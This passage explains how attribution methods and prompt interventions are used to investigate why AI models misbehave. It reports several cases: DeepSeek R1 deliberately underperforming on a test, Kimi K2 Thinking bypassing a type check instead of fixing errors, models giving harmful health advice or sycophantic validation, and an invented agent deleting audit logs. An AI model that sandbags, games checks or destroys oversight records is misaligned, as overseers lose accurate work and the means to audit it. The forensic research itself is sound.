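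### Latents behind misaligned completions

The copyright tag was easy to spot partly because it was in the same corner of many pictures. Words in different prompts do not line up this way, but sparse autoencoder latents are the same for every prompt, so researchers can average each latent's score across prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used this averaging in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to study two misbehaving models at OpenAI.

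Fine-tuning had taught one model to give inaccurate health information, and the model then misbehaved on other subjects too. The other model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers chose prompts that sometimes led to bad completions and sometimes to acceptable ones. They collected pairs of completions to the same prompt, 35 from the first model and 148 from the second.

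To measure how much a latent contributed to a completion, a researcher could replace its strength at a prompt token with its average strength over many prompts, and see how much less likely the completion becomes. That is too slow for an autoencoder with 2 million latents, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimated the effect from the gradient, as in attribution patching:

δᵢₜ(C) = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

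Here C is the completion, aₜ is the activation at prompt token t, ā is the average activation, and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The gradient gₜ is that of the loss, which is −log P(C). For a bad completion C and an acceptable one C′,

attribution difference of latent i = average over pairs and tokens of [ δᵢₜ(C) − δᵢₜ(C′) ]

The prompt comes before both completions, so aₜ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. Suppose a latent is 2 units above its average at one token, and the gradient along it is −0.3 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the acceptable one. Then δ is 0.6 for the bad completion and −0.2 for the acceptable one, a difference of 0.8. By this estimate, returning the latent to its average at that token would multiply the odds of the bad completion, relative to the acceptable one, by e^−0.8, or about 0.45.

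A latent that stays at its average strength on a prompt gets an attribution score of zero under this method, however large its gradient. The researchers explain that gradients alone are better for finding latents that could produce a behaviour, while attributions are better for finding latents that did contribute to it.

Taking the difference between two completions removes some of what they have in common, and averaging over pairs reduces noise from the choice of prompts and words. If the errors were independent across pairs, averaging over 35 pairs would shrink them by a factor of about 6, and averaging over 148 pairs by about 12. But averaging does not remove an error that always has the same sign, such as a consistent underestimate for a saturated latent. It can also hide rare causes. A latent with an attribution difference of 3.5 on one prompt and 0 on the other 34 would average only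 0.1, although it might be the main cause of the one incident under investigation.

The researchers selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences and, for comparison, the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then tested both lists by steering, suppressing latents in the misaligned model and strengthening them in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. For both behaviours, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger.

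This is good evidence that attributions can help generate useful hypotheses, because steering is a separate measurement and the two lists were the same length. But the activation list was a weak baseline, since a latent can become more active after fine-tuning without causing the behaviour.

The same latent ranked first by attribution difference in both studies. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments. The researchers call it the "provocative" latent. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list.

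Successful steering shows that a latent can produce a behaviour, but not that it produced the original completions. Steering may push a latent to strengths it never reaches on ordinary prompts. Wang and Veitch also found that edits at random locations can work as well as those at carefully chosen locations, although Dupre la Tour and Mossing partly addressed this by comparing their results with steering on random latents. Completions steered with the provocative latent were aggressive and often used violent or extreme rhetoric. A grader might mark such text as misaligned even if the original model gave bad answers for some other reason.

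A more direct test would be to make the replacement whose effect the attribution estimates, using the original prompts and completions. Replacing each latent at all prompt tokens at once would take 140 million forward passes for 2 million latents and 35 pairs, but only 7,000 for the top 100 latents. A large effect would show that the latent contributed to those completions, but not that the model wanted to provoke anyone, because the researchers chose the label "provocative" after looking at associated words and texts.

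### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested attributions on mistakes that nobody had planted or trained into a model. They collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, coding and long agent tasks averaging 12,374 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then used a version of LRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

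Most failures did not fit this format. The researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for 41% of the mathematics failures, but for only 17% to 21% of failures on the other three benchmarks. On three of the four benchmarks, this was most often because they could not find a single token that would have put the model back on course. The same problem could easily arise when an agent's misconduct develops over many steps.

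The researchers judged that a map of the input tokens was enough to explain most failures among the usable cases from the instruction, coding and agent benchmarks. Many mathematics failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the network's layers. In one, the model correctly began 1.0175²⁰ with 1.4 but then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Explaining this error would probably require tracing how the network computes powers, which a map of the prompt cannot show.

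The answer also depended on who read the map. Two annotators independently judged whether each failure was clear from the token map, clear only from the trace through the layers, or unexplained. At first they agreed on 71% of instruction failures, 50% of mathematics failures and 47% of coding failures. After they discussed their criteria, agreement on coding failures rose to 88%. An auditor who relies on one person's reading of a map therefore adds a source of error that comparing attribution methods would not detect.

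The maps for one of the failures conflicted. The prompt asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan and prohibited commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. The gradient map gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while two versions of LRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues see this as a sign that the gradient map is less faithful.

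That conclusion assumes the rule about commas had a strong influence on a model that had just broken it. The Shakespearean style may have mattered more. To find out, an investigator could delete the rule and measure how the preference for a comma changes, then restore the rule and ask for a plain style instead.

The researchers' test on 60 failures is better evidence. They masked tokens in order of attribution score until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. They had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with their main version of LRP, 2.0 with the other version and 3.7 with gradients, which failed in 2 of the 60 cases. LRP therefore gave a better list of tokens to test than gradients did. But they counted any change of first choice as a success, even a change to another wrong token, and did not compare these results with masking tokens in random order.

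### Finding out why a model misbehaved

Showing that a model relied on a feature does not establish its motive, even if the claim passes every test. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls investigations into why a model acted as it did "model forensics". *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, sets out a two-step procedure. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the prompt or environment to test what each hypothesis predicts. Since nobody knows the true motive, the paper uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

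Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, give an example where an attribution map would have been little help. They gave DeepSeek R1 a mathematics test along with documentation stating that a score above 50% would lead developers to make it unlearn skills instead of deploying it. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. It might have been protecting itself, or it might have misread the documentation as an instruction to do badly. Under either explanation, the passage about the 50% limit would strongly affect the answers, so even a perfectly accurate map highlighting it could not distinguish between them.

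The investigators rewrote the materials to make clear that the user was not asking for a low score, but kept the consequences the same. Underperformance fell to 4.2%. A model trying to avoid unlearning would still have had a reason to underperform, so the result strongly favours confusion about the instructions as the explanation.

Changes to the context can also mislead. When the investigators added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure R1's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, it often acknowledged the sentence but argued that the documentation took priority. Someone who looked only at those runs might have concluded that R1 was protecting itself.

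Overlapping causes are a problem here too, as with low oversight and missing logs in the toy model. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, the model Kimi K2.5 was improving an email to investors when it found that the main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the investigators had removed several other reasons for disclosure. Kimi's explanations did not reliably identify the causes either. Removing the ethical concerns had the largest effect of any single change, but Kimi cited another reason more often.

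### The Kimi K2 case

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic type check to a software library, then add and commit a small marker file. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The instructions required the model to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it found a workaround instead. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

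The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall steadily as they reduced the number of errors. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when someone describes the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

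The investigators then asked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. If it did, it might try to hide the workaround, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would find it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly. They concluded that the model did tend to avoid effort, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

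They also warned that the cover-up test could have missed misalignment, because the model might have recognised the test, found it confusing or been unwilling to hide its work even though it knew the user would object. Suppose a model that knows it is violating the user's wishes shows a cover-up in 40% of such tests, and a model that does not know appears to show one in 5%. Finding no cover-up then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, for the claim that the model knew. This would lower a 20% probability that the model knew to only about 14%.

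### What a map could have added

The investigators could have computed an attribution map at the point where Kimi chose between fixing an error and working around it. Runs from the same starting point sometimes led to different choices, so they could also have averaged attribution differences over pairs of runs, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did. If the map had highlighted the long list of type errors, they might have thought to test the effect of reducing the number of errors, but they could already get that idea from reading Kimi's reasoning.

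The map might also have highlighted the model's sentence saying that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, since the model wrote it before acting. The investigators would then need another map, for an earlier point in the run, to investigate what led the model to write it.

Maps would be more useful if a model's reasoning were missing or unreadable, because investigators would then need another source of hypotheses. They could also save time on long transcripts. The post suggests a kind of binary search, in which investigators restart the run from different points to find the turn that changed the outcome. For a transcript of 200 turns, this takes about eight rounds, each with many runs. Investigators could use a map to choose which turns to try first.

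However, no saliency map could have replaced the third-person test, because a high score for the list of errors would be consistent with a model avoiding work, treating the errors as outside its task, or trying not to break the library.

Anthropic has already experimented with a related tool, attribution graphs, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. These graphs trace how a model's internal features contribute to one another and to its output. In a later investigation of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found that the model tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. Low attribution scores for that evidence could suggest that the model had disregarded it, but could not confirm this. A better test would be to make the evidence stronger or clearer and see whether the model stops.

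### A worked report on two conflicting maps

The following incident is invented. A company asked an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deleted the audit logs instead of moving them to an archive. An audit team chose two attribution methods in advance and applied both to the logit for "delete" minus the logit for "archive" at the point where the agent chose its command. Both methods used the same baseline.

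| Sentence in the prompt | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody reads the audit logs." | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| "The disk is 98% full." | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| "Please finish by six o'clock." | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The maps explain the same output score and use the same units and baseline, but the two methods consider different changes to the prompt. The team also doubled the number of steps for Integrated Gradients and found almost no change in the scores, so estimation error does not explain the conflict. Before any intervention, the team could justify this wording:

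Gradient times input scored the sentence about disk space highest, and Integrated Gradients scored the sentence about the audit logs highest. The two methods measure different things, so they can disagree without either calculation being wrong. The team will test both sentences, because the maps alone do not establish that changing either one would have changed the agent's choice.

The team could not yet report that the agent deleted the logs because nobody read them. It also could not report that the lack of readers made no difference, although one map gave the sentence about nobody reading the logs a score close to zero. If the team had error rates from similar models with known answers, it could report how strongly each map supported a claim that the agent relied on that sentence.

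The team then replaced "Nobody reads the audit logs" with "The security team reads the audit logs every day", and changed the disk from 98% full to 40% full. The team ran the agent 200 times with each combination and counted how often the agent deleted the logs.

| Disk | Nobody reads the logs | The security team reads the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 98% full | 120 runs (60%) | 116 runs (58%) |
| 40% full | 44 runs (22%) | 10 runs (5%) |

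The team could now make specific reliance claims:

Stating that the disk was 40% full instead of 98% full, with the rest of the original prompt unchanged, lowered the deletion rate by 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 29 to 47). When the prompt still gave 98%, stating that the security team read the logs lowered the rate by 2 points, which may be chance (interval: −8 to 12). When the prompt gave 40%, the same statement lowered it by 17 points (interval: 11 to 23). These results apply to this version of the agent and to the wordings tested.

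Gradient times input correctly ranked the disk sentence above the log sentence for single changes to the original prompt. But if the team had relied on that map alone, it might not have tested the log sentence and might have missed its effect when the disk had plenty of space. Integrated Gradients gave the team a reason to test the log sentence, although the experiment does not support ranking that sentence above the disk sentence.

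These results do not settle the motive. The agent may have been trying to avoid scrutiny, or it may have treated files that nobody reads as disposable. To distinguish between these explanations, the team set the disk to 40% full again and replaced the audit logs with old build records that nobody read and that had no role in oversight. The agent deleted the build records in 42 of 200 runs, compared with 44 for the audit logs. The report could then add:

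The agent deleted unread build records about as often as unread audit logs. This is better explained by the agent treating unread files as disposable than by it trying to avoid oversight. The team did not test whether the agent behaves differently when the logs record its own violations, so they cannot rule out that it tries to avoid oversight in that situation.
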